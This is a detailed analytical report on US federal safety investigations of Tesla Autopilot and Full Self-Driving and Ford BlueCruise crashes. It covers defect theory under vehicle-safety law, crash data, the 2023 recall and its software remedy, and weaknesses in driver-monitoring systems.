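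Whitfield found that the mileage at which Autosteer was installed was missing for more than half of the cars. When NHTSA could not tell whether miles were driven before or after installation, it counted them as zero, which removed far more miles from the "before" period than from the "after" period. Suppose, for example, that a group of cars had 10 airbag crashes in 10 million miles before installation, a rate of 1 per million. If 4 million of those miles are missing, the 10 crashes are divided by only 6 million miles, and the rate appears to be 1.67. If the true rate stays at 1 after installation, it will appear to have fallen by 40%.

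Only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, or 13%, had complete mileage data and had been driven both before and after installation. In that group, the crash rate rose by 59%.

Safety Research & Strategies is an advocacy firm that has sued the Department of Transportation six times over public records, and its founder often works with Whitfield, so its account is partisan. But the flaw in the denominator is easy to follow and is enough to invalidate the 40% figure. The 59% figure should not replace it, because it comes from a small, nonrandom group of cars and leaves out every car sold with Autosteer already installed. It also counts all miles, as NHTSA's figure did. The data can't show whether Autosteer made driving safer or more dangerous.

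Tesla went on citing the 40% figure after later crashes, and NHTSA backed away from it in May 2018. Better evidence on other makes has since pointed to no effect. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a 2024 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that compared Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems. After allowing for other differences, the study found no lower crash rate in cars with the systems.

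NHTSA did not mention the 40% figure in the conclusion of its 2017 report, so its decision to close the investigation does not strictly depend on it. But a large apparent safety benefit must have made it easier to regard the remaining risk as reasonable.

### The NTSB's account of the same crash

The NTSB adopted its own report on the Williston crash in September 2017, eight months after NHTSA closed its case. NTSB investigators found from the car's log that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. In that time, the system detected Brown's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds.

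The log also shows that the instrument panel displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times. Six of those warnings escalated to a first chime, and none reached the second, louder one. Brown touched the wheel after each warning and then apparently let go again. The longest stretch between alerts without a detected hand was nearly six minutes. The monitoring worked as Tesla had designed it, but Brown still drove in the way it was supposed to prevent.

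Much of this took place on roads that Autopilot was not meant for. Brown had used it for almost half an hour on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road. US-27A had a median, but also intersections and private driveways where vehicles could cross in front of him. NTSB investigators distinguished between *hard constraints*, which the software enforces, and *soft constraints*, which are only advice. Seat belts and some speed limits were hard constraints, while the type of road was a soft one.

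The board found that the probable causes were the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It said that Autopilot's design had contributed to the overreliance by letting Brown disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. It called steering torque a "poor surrogate" for attention, since driving is mainly a visual task and a person can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires intervention, which suggests that Brown's behaviour was not just a personal failing.

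Two of the board's recommendations to the six companies then selling Level 2 cars in the United States return throughout the later cases:

- **H-17-41** asked them to build in safeguards that limit an automated system to the conditions it was designed for.
- **H-17-42** asked them to find a better way of sensing whether drivers are engaged, and of alerting them when they are not.

Another recommendation, H-17-38, asked NHTSA to develop a way of checking that carmakers had installed the safeguards in H-17-41.

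Limiting Autopilot by road type looks like a feasible alternative design, because Tesla's software already used map data to classify roads. It classified State Road 24 as "non-preferred" and capped the car's speed there at 5 mph over the limit. It classified US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed 90 mph. A lock based on these categories would have kept Autopilot off for the first part of Brown's trip but allowed it where he died. To prevent the crash, Tesla would have had to exclude every road with cross traffic.

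Christopher Hart, by then an ordinary member of the board, thought the manual was unclear about whether drivers could use Autosteer on US-27A. In a concurring statement, which the chairman joined, he wrote that the road is "arguably a highway" and so arguably one where the manual permitted it. He also thought that few owners read the manual, and that some who do will still test how far they can push the car. He added that ordinary drivers may take the name "Autopilot" to mean that they can stop paying attention, whereas airline pilots know that they still have a crucial job when an autopilot is flying.

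### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 22 January 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. The vehicle ahead moved over to avoid a fire truck parked across the lane with its lights flashing. With nothing to follow, Autopilot accelerated toward the 80 mph its driver had set, and the car hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the system had been on for just over 29 minutes of the trip and had detected hands on the wheel for 78 seconds, none of them in the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. That did not set off an alert because the car had slowed below 25 mph in traffic, and at that speed the software allowed ten minutes without detecting hands on the wheel.

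The driver's account suggests that people can misuse Autopilot even when they know the car can't fully drive itself. He had not read the manual, but a Tesla salesman had shown him how to use the system, and he told investigators that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. He still had coffee and a bagel with him and never saw the fire truck. He also said he had kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. The torque sensor can register a driver's hand when the driver isn't looking at the road and, if his account is true, can also miss a hand that is on the wheel.

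The board had listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor in the Williston crash, but at Culver City it made the design part of the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and his disregard of Tesla's warnings. Tesla considered Interstate 405 suitable for Autopilot, so limits on where the system could run would not have helped. Only better driver monitoring, or a system that could recognise a stopped fire truck in time, would have helped.

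By then, five of the six companies had replied to the board's recommendation H-17-42 and explained what they were doing to keep drivers engaged. Tesla still had not replied almost two years after the board issued it.

The NTSB's next Autopilot investigation concerned a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, where the driver had been playing a game on his phone. In its 2020 report the board called this a clear example of intentional misuse, as opposed to inattention caused by having nothing to do. It nonetheless addressed most of its recommendations to carmakers and regulators. It asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot and make sure that Tesla corrected any safety defects (H-20-2), to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring that would "account for foreseeable misuse of the automation" (H-20-3), and to make those standards compulsory (H-20-4). It also repeated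 H-17-42. The board evidently thought a carmaker should expect drivers to play games at the wheel, even though this driver had done so on purpose.

The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one at Williston. A truck leaving a farm slowed but did not stop at a stop sign, and began to cross US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph with Autopilot on went under the truck's trailer, which tore off the car's roof. The Tesla's 50-year-old driver had not braked or steered, and he died.

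The board again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on Autopilot, and named the system's design as a contributing factor. This time, in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB also named Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to the conditions it was meant for. It took the unusual step of naming another federal agency's inaction as well, because NHTSA had not developed the method of checking safeguards that the board requested after Williston.

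Tesla had made some changes after Williston, including a September 2016 update that made the timing of the alerts depend partly on the type of road. But drivers could still turn Autopilot on wherever it detected adequate lane markings, which is the opposite of what the board had recommended in H-17-41. In 2026 the board still rated one company's response to H-17-42 "unacceptable" and the other five acceptable. It did not name the company, though Tesla was the only one that had failed to reply by 2019.

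NHTSA's record is more mixed. In June 2020 it told the board it was continuing its research on driver monitoring. In 2021 it ordered carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system had been on within the previous 30 seconds, and the board welcomed this as a way to watch for defects. The board rated NHTSA's response to H-20-2 acceptable, but the recommendation was still open in 2026. The monitoring standards were never issued, and SAE International showed little interest in working on them. In 2026, after two fatal crashes involving Fords, the board replaced H-20-3 and H-20-4 with a new recommendation.

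### Why the two agencies disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from the agencies' different purposes. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, could name Autopilot's design as a factor without showing that a better one would have been worth the money. By law, nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the crash. NHTSA was deciding whether to pursue a case that could end in an order to fix 43,781 cars. If Tesla had resisted, the agency would have had to persuade a court of a significant number of failures and an unreasonable risk. One can consistently think that Autopilot's design contributed to Brown's death and that the evidence in January 2017 would not have supported a recall.

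NHTSA compared Autopilot with Tesla's intentions and with competitors' systems, and it did well on both counts. Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes and Volvo all had models that also relied on steering torque. The NTSB instead considered how people behave and what was becoming possible. It pointed to a Cadillac system that used a small camera to follow the driver's head, and to a United Nations rule, due to take effect in 2018, that would require a warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and a controlled shutdown after a minute. These are good candidates for a reasonable alternative design, but the board did not estimate what they would cost or how many crashes they would prevent. A court applying the risk-utility test would want to know both.

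NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed most directly about the alerts. NHTSA considered them a safeguard and thought Tesla had shown that it took misuse seriously by building and then tightening them. The NTSB thought the safeguard did not work, because Brown had responded to every alert and still wasn't watching the road. NHTSA's report did not say how long he had held the wheel. The NTSB had the better evidence on the question both agencies thought mattered, which was whether the design dealt adequately with a foreseeably inattentive driver.

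However, NHTSA had to judge the whole fleet, and this evidence was about only one driver. There had still been few serious crashes, Autopilot had been on the road for only 15 months, and the agency relied heavily on data that Tesla supplied. The NTSB also depended on Tesla, because only Tesla could retrieve and interpret the log from Brown's car. The board complained that nobody could check such data independently.

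The presumption in *Wheels* that a significant number of failures happened in ordinary use let NHTSA work with incomplete evidence. But NHTSA did not count a crash as a failure if the driver was inattentive and the system had performed as designed. The summary table on its closing form has a zero in every row, including the one for deaths, although the text directly below it describes how Brown died. Under this method, crashes like his could not establish a defect trend. NHTSA took a different approach in the investigation that led to the 2023 recall.

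## The 2023 Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened a new preliminary evaluation of Autopilot, PE21-020, on 13 August 2021. The agency listed eleven collisions since January 2018 in which Teslas with Autopilot on had hit police cars, fire trucks or other vehicles that had stopped to deal with an earlier crash. The oldest was the Culver City crash. From the start, NHTSA also planned to examine how Tesla monitored drivers and kept them engaged, which soon became the main subject. The case led to a recall of 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, even though nobody had found a broken part.

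### Drivers who obeyed the alerts

By June 2022 NHTSA had found six more crashes of this kind, some into road-maintenance trucks. It had also dropped one because the parked vehicle was out of traffic with its lights off. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that all sixteen remaining crashes happened on controlled-access highways, so the drivers were using Autosteer on the kind of road Tesla designed it for.

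In the crashes captured on video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes for which NHTSA had more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, yet every car had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of those cars had shown no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of the nine had shown none since the driver last turned Autopilot on. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the crash.

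Most of these drivers had apparently done what Tesla's monitoring required and still had not reacted to a stopped emergency vehicle in plain view. The NTSB had described the same problem at Williston, but one driver was weak evidence about a whole fleet. NHTSA now had evidence from a group of crashes.

The agency also looked closely at 191 crashes of all kinds and set aside 85 because of outside factors or insufficient evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was a driver who did not respond adequately to what was happening on the road. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about, such as snow, rain or roads that were not limited-access highways. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the 106, and in 37 of those the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the crash.

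On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, a step it must take before it can demand a recall, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*. The investigation had started with 765,000 cars and now covered an estimated 830,000, Automotive Fleet reported.

In the upgrade document, NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable in light of the system's design or operation. The reference to design adds to *Wheels* because a driver-assist system can change how the driver behaves, whereas GM's wheels did not make anyone load a truck more heavily (although the misleading weight plate may have). The maker of a driver-assist system therefore has to predict how an hour of smooth automatic steering will affect people's attention,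 as well as what careless drivers do anyway.

### The 956 crashes

NHTSA then reviewed 956 crashes, reported up to 30 August 2023, in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Its staff could study video, data recorders and car logs in depth for 446 of them, dating from January 2018 to August 2022. For the 510 later crashes, they relied mainly on the written accounts in Tesla's mandatory crash reports and had video and logs for only some. NHTSA thought the later crashes supported the same conclusions, but the evidence from them is thinner.

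NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks the total down as follows:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
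| Set aside: unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA treated the 467 crashes in the first three rows as relevant to the defect. The other five rows total 489 crashes. NHTSA has separately investigated Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that also drives on city streets.

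All 13 fatal crashes in the relevant group were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary closing its analysis on 25 April 2024, refers to "at least 13" fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse played an apparent role. "At least" is fair because some of the 131 crashes with too little information may belong in this group. NHTSA also excluded crashes that it blamed on other vehicles, so the 13 crashes do not account for every death in a Tesla with Autopilot on.

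The case rests mainly on frontal collisions, which NHTSA grouped together because an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. For 109 of them, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible before impact: ten seconds or more in 19 crashes, five to ten in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in eight. NHTSA argued that even in those eight, an attentive driver could have made the crash less severe.

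NHTSA also had data on what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, was much like the one that killed Joshua Brown seven years earlier. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time.

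The 111 accidental cancellations involved a different mistake. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering and drifted off the road. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in depth, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Mode confusion had already appeared in the 2017 investigation, but NHTSA did not treat it as part of a defect at the time.

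The 145 crashes on slippery roads fit the rest of the case less well. The car lost grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane almost at once, so a more watchful driver might not have had time to do much. The foreseeable misuse was turning Autopilot on in conditions where Tesla advised against it. Better driver monitoring would not prevent that, but software that disabled Autopilot on very wet roads might.

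### Strong control and weak monitoring

NHTSA's theory of the defect combines two features of Autopilot, neither of which would have to be a defect by itself. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Autopilot does a lot of the driving and is easy to turn on. NHTSA calls the first of these high *control authority*. Both encourage drivers to trust the system.
2. A driver who trusts it pays less attention to the road. Since this is a normal human reaction, the maker should expect it.
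3. Tesla's monitoring was supposed to keep drivers attentive, but they could satisfy it with a hand on the wheel while looking elsewhere.
4. Sooner or later the car meets something it cannot handle, such as a truck parked across the lane. Neither the system nor the driver reacts, and the car hits it at speed.

NHTSA wrote in its closing summary that Tesla's "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities". It located the defect in this mismatch, which created a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

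The same monitoring might be good enough in a car with a less capable system. If a lane-keeping system drifts and often needs correcting, the driver has to keep steering and will probably keep watching the road too. A system as capable as Autopilot might also be acceptable with a camera that quickly detects when the driver looks away. A maker can therefore correct a mismatch between the system and its monitoring by watching the driver more closely or by limiting what the system does and where it does it.

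This argument depended on comparing Tesla with other carmakers. NHTSA sent questions to twelve of them in 2021 and later evaluated rival Level 2 systems itself. It concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined permissive capabilities with weak monitoring.

When a driver tried to adjust Autopilot's course by hand, the wheel resisted, and if the driver pushed harder, Autosteer turned itself off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot's design gave drivers a reason to leave the wheel alone, even though a Level 2 system needs them to stay involved in the driving. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it thought suggested that the driver was not in control. Other makers mostly used words such as "assist" or "team", which suggest that the driver still has a job.

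NHTSA treated the eight seconds in which a driver could have braked as evidence against Tesla, though a carmaker would normally use them as evidence that the driver was at fault. It reasoned that driver monitoring exists to keep people attentive, so a crash that any attentive person would have avoided is also a failure of the monitoring, at least when the car had accepted the driver as engaged. NHTSA could therefore count such crashes as evidence of a defect even though no part had broken.

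A weak point in the theory, which Tesla could have pressed in court, is that drivers of ordinary cars also look away and hit stopped vehicles. To show that Autopilot made this worse, one would want the rate of such crashes per mile with Autopilot, with rival systems and with neither, but NHTSA did not have reliable figures. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if an airbag or similar device has fired, and airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that police recorded in 2021. The cars also need a working antenna and a mobile signal. Most rival makers relied on customers to tell them about a crash, so comparing raw report counts would have been unfair to Tesla.

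NHTSA therefore based its finding on the circumstances of the crashes, including how long the hazard was visible and what the driver and the car did, rather than on a comparison of crash rates. Those circumstances are good evidence that the monitoring failed in these crashes, but weaker evidence of how many a better design would have prevented. NHTSA might well have won in court anyway, given the low thresholds in *Wheels* and the 1977 cases, but the court would first have had to decide whether a lapse of attention counts as a failure in the way a broken part does.

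### What had changed since 2017

The legal standard had not changed, since NHTSA had already applied *Wheels* to inattentive drivers in 2017. But the agency had different evidence this time and used it differently.

In 2017 NHTSA had few serious crashes to study, and it called a lapse of attention as long as Brown's uncommon. In the later investigation, drivers had at least five seconds to react in more than half of the frontal collisions where NHTSA could measure the time. The two sets of crashes are not strictly comparable, but long lapses no longer looked rare. Much of the new data came from reports filed under NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order.

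Unlike NHTSA's 2017 closing form, its 2024 form included crashes in which Autopilot had performed as designed. It recorded 467 crashes, 54 injuries and 14 deaths. NHTSA had earlier credited Tesla with considering misuse and building in safeguards, but now asked whether those safeguards kept drivers' eyes on the road.

Tesla and NHTSA had also faced outside pressure. In 2020 the NTSB criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" and complained about NHTSA's oversight, as Lincoln Daily News noted when NHTSA upgraded the case. The recall came about six years after the board's diagnosis of the Williston crash and adopted much of it.

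### Tesla's side

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings between 16 October and 4 December 2023 and told the company that it expected a voluntary recall. Tesla agreed to the recall on 5 December and filed its report a week later. In the chronology of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that it was acting "while not concurring with the agency's analysis" and "in the interest of resolving" the investigation.

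Tesla began its description of the defect by assigning responsibility to the driver. When Autosteer is on, it wrote, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" and must keep their attention on the road and hands on the wheel at all times. It then listed the system's existing alerts and restrictions, and only then conceded that, in certain circumstances, their prominence and scope "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. It did not report a cause, although the form has a space for one.

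This wording calls the driver's conduct misuse throughout, which let Tesla keep its view that the driver is at fault. That makes little difference to a recall, because if the misuse is foreseeable and the controls do not adequately prevent it, the car can be defective whoever was at fault for a particular crash. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with" Tesla's conclusion in the report. That is true of the one sentence about insufficient controls, but Tesla never endorsed the idea of a mismatch or the view that its monitoring was weaker than its rivals'.

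Tesla also reported nine warranty claims that might relate to the problem, compared with NHTSA's 467 crashes. The gap suggests that relying on the usual sources of defect data is risky here. Owners take a car in for repair when something stops working, so a driver's inattention doesn't lead to a warranty claim.

Tesla argued publicly that Autopilot made people safer, saying in a statement quoted in EV InFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* that its customers were "far safer" if they could decide for themselves when to use it. The company cited one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, against one per 1.4 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. The comparison is seriously flawed because Tesla intends Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without Autopilot, while the other figure includes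 city streets. NHTSA also noted that Tesla's published rates typically cover only crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed.

A product can prevent more injuries than it causes and still be defective if a modest change would prevent many of the remaining injuries. Tesla needed to show that stricter monitoring or tighter limits would have cost too much or driven people away from a useful system, and better crash rates would not have shown either.

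Because Tesla eventually agreed to the recall, NHTSA did not have to take its theory to court. Carmakers know the agency's view, but no judge in a recall case has decided whether a mismatch between control and monitoring is a defect under the Safety Act. Juries in damages suits have considered Autopilot's design, but under different legal rules.

### The software remedy

Tesla began sending out the repair over the air on or shortly after 12 December 2023, at no cost to owners. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

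- A new setting lets the driver turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this setting, an accidental override of the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows down noticeably and the driver realises that Autopilot is off.
- The car demands more attention when it approaches traffic controls away from highways.
- It monitors the driver more closely just after Autopilot comes on.
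- A driver whom the system has forced out of Autopilot three or five times, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera, loses access to it for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the attention alert is larger and higher on the screen.

These changes mostly affect warnings and the penalties for ignoring them. Drivers could still turn Autopilot on away from highways, although the NTSB had been asking Tesla since 2017 to confine it to suitable roads. The changes also left Autopilot's high control authority in place, so closing the gap depended almost entirely on the monitoring. None of the five changes targeted slippery roads, which accounted for almost a third of the crashes behind the recall.

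The repair reached owners quickly. Tesla had updated 1.82 million cars by the end of March 2024 and 2,007,492 by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is almost 99% of the recalled cars, far above the 75% response rate for free repairs that Judge Leventhal cited in 1975. Software updates make it much easier to get a remedy into every car, but NHTSA still had to find out whether the remedy worked.

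NHTSA had doubts about the remedy, so it opened a recall query, RQ24-009, on the day it closed the engineering analysis. The opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of grip and five followed an accidental override, so all three types of crash had continued. None involved a reported injury. Twenty crashes among nearly two million cars show that the remedy did not prevent every such crash, but without mileage figures they can't show whether it helped. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage for cars with and without the update.

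The agency's other concerns were about the design of the remedy. Its test centre covered the cabin camera, compared cars before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. That result matters most for older cars that have no camera. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and the testers could switch it on or off while driving. As a safeguard against driver confusion, it is of limited use if confused drivers have to find it in a menu. Tesla had also altered the extra monitoring after releasing it.

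NHTSA also asked why the remedy did not include two updates that Tesla had issued outside the recall, one to reduce hydroplaning crashes and one to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. If a maker fixes a safety problem through routine updates, owners may never learn that there was a defect, and the agency has no formal occasion to check the repair. The agency also wanted to know whether Tesla had tested the recall features on human participants and whether it had ever estimated how many crashes they would prevent.

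NHTSA appears not to have announced an outcome by late 2026, two and a half years after it opened the query, although its own target for a recall query is eight months. People outside the agency cannot easily judge whether the remedy works. For example, in August 2026 a 2021 Model Y crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed the driver of an oncoming SUV. Local reports described a driver who had lost control, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median and killed*, matched the crash to a partly redacted report in which Tesla had told NHTSA that its driver assistance was "Verified Engaged". The report does not make clear whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD, so the crash is not clear evidence for or against the remedy.

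### When the system itself breaks the rules

The recall concerned drivers who stopped watching the road while their cars generally drove as Tesla intended. NHTSA's main investigation of FSD is based on the complaint that the car breaks traffic law, even though the driver may be watching. NHTSA opened this preliminary evaluation, PE25-012, on 7 October 2025, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Tesla classes FSD as a Level 2 system, like Autopilot, so the driver remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

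NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Many involved red lights. In six reported crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered an intersection on a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the Teslas had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action to fix the problem there. Other cars entered the oncoming lane or went straight from a turn-only lane.

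If an attentive driver cannot prevent such a crash, Tesla cannot blame it on misuse. In the terms of *Wheels*, the failure happened in specified use, so nobody needs to ask what abuse the maker should have foreseen. Tesla will likely answer that the driver's job at Level 2 is to correct the car's mistakes, so an attentive driver would have braked. NHTSA anticipated this by making timing the main issue. It is examining whether some of FSD's manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" because they come without warning. A driver who has watched the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to pull out again before the light changes.

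By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 mandatory crash reports and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). It had also included violations at railway crossings in its definition of the alleged defect. It told Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation.

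In the Autopilot recall, NHTSA took an attentive driver having had time to react as a sign that the monitoring had failed. With FSD, it would be worse for Tesla if an attentive driver had no time to react. The two findings point to different defects, even if Tesla might complain that it loses either way. The first calls for better driver monitoring, and the second for a car that stays stopped at a red light. Some crashes may involve both problems, since a driver who has come to trust FSD will be slower to catch its mistakes.

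In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into what happens when FSD's cameras can't see properly. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26-002, on 18 March 2026. The analysis now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that glare or airborne material such as dust had degraded the cameras in the nine crashes under review, one of which was fatal. The software that should detect this either missed it or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla started work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

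This case falls between the other two. The system fails, and the driver is supposed to compensate but may not know about the failure. A person can see that the sun is low without realising that the car no longer detects the vehicle ahead. NHTSA wrote in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, that the drivers may have been unaware either of the problem or that they had to intervene. It also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and evidence that its engineers knew what radar had contributed would help NHTSA show that a safer design was feasible.

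The July letter appears to be the latest public step in that investigation. The investigation into traffic violations was still a preliminary evaluation in September 2026, with no recall, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). It has also exceeded NHTSA's eight-month target. Electrek lists a third federal inquiry, into whether Tesla reports its crashes properly.

Tesla has changed some of its language. Sina reports that a California administrative judge ruled in December 2025 that the name "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) was false, and that the state's motor vehicle department dropped a planned 30-day licence suspension after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and labelled FSD as "Supervised". The company still promotes FSD as much safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA in June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the supporting statistics misleading and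 noted that such claims may shape how drivers use the system. If the claims do have that effect, they help make misuse foreseeable.

Driver misuse is no longer an issue once a car has no driver to supervise it. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, which it estimates number 1,000. The petitioner alleges that the automated driving system breaks the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). NHTSA has recorded four reports and no crashes, and has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, Tesla cannot argue that someone in the car should have been paying attention.

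## The Ford BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways. It already had the two kinds of safeguard that the NTSB had been asking Tesla to adopt since 2017: a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's eyes, and a restriction that limited hands-free mode to mapped, limited-access highways Ford had approved. Yet within eight days in early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people.

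The BlueCruise crashes are a harder case for the idea of foreseeable misuse than the Autopilot crashes were. NHTSA had faulted Tesla for pairing capable automation with weaker driver monitoring than its rivals used. Ford's monitoring was among the better systems, and both Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated BlueCruise favourably. If drivers misuse even this system, its maker can fairly ask what more it should have done.

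### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Mach-E did not brake or swerve, and the Honda's driver died. Investigators never found out why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the Texas legal limit.

The road was straight, dry and lit. The NTSB calculated in its report of 31 March 2026 that the Honda had been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver further ahead had seen it and changed lanes. The Ford's driver showed no signs of intoxication. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. According to Ford's notes, he later said he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

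At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was traveling at 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. One man was standing beside the Elantra and the other was getting out of it when the Ford struck, killing both.

The 23-year-old woman driving the Ford had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. An image from the car's camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. She had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. At her speed, the curve and crest of the road limited her view of the Elantra to about five seconds at most, and a car that swerved out of the lane ahead of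 her may have shortened it further. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds.

### What the system accepted as attention

BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. In most situations, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In theory, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2, looking away 96% of the time without an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 530 feet during each look away.

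The San Antonio driver's last five seconds followed a milder version of this pattern. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he watched the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds respectively. The software recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and each time he had looked up and then gone back to the screen. The board estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That is slightly too high, because the look that set off the first alert must have begun more than 30 seconds before impact.

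Drivers who only glance at the road can easily miss a stopped car, especially when they don't expect one. In experiments cited by the NTSB, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) showed people short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) found that drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. After looks shorter than 1.1 seconds, drivers took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

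In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking through the windshield for the full five seconds before impact. To find out how, investigators put a stand-in driver in the same position as the Philadelphia driver in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. The system recorded that he was looking at the instruments when he looked at the bare top of the steering wheel, but at the road when he looked at a phone held there. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

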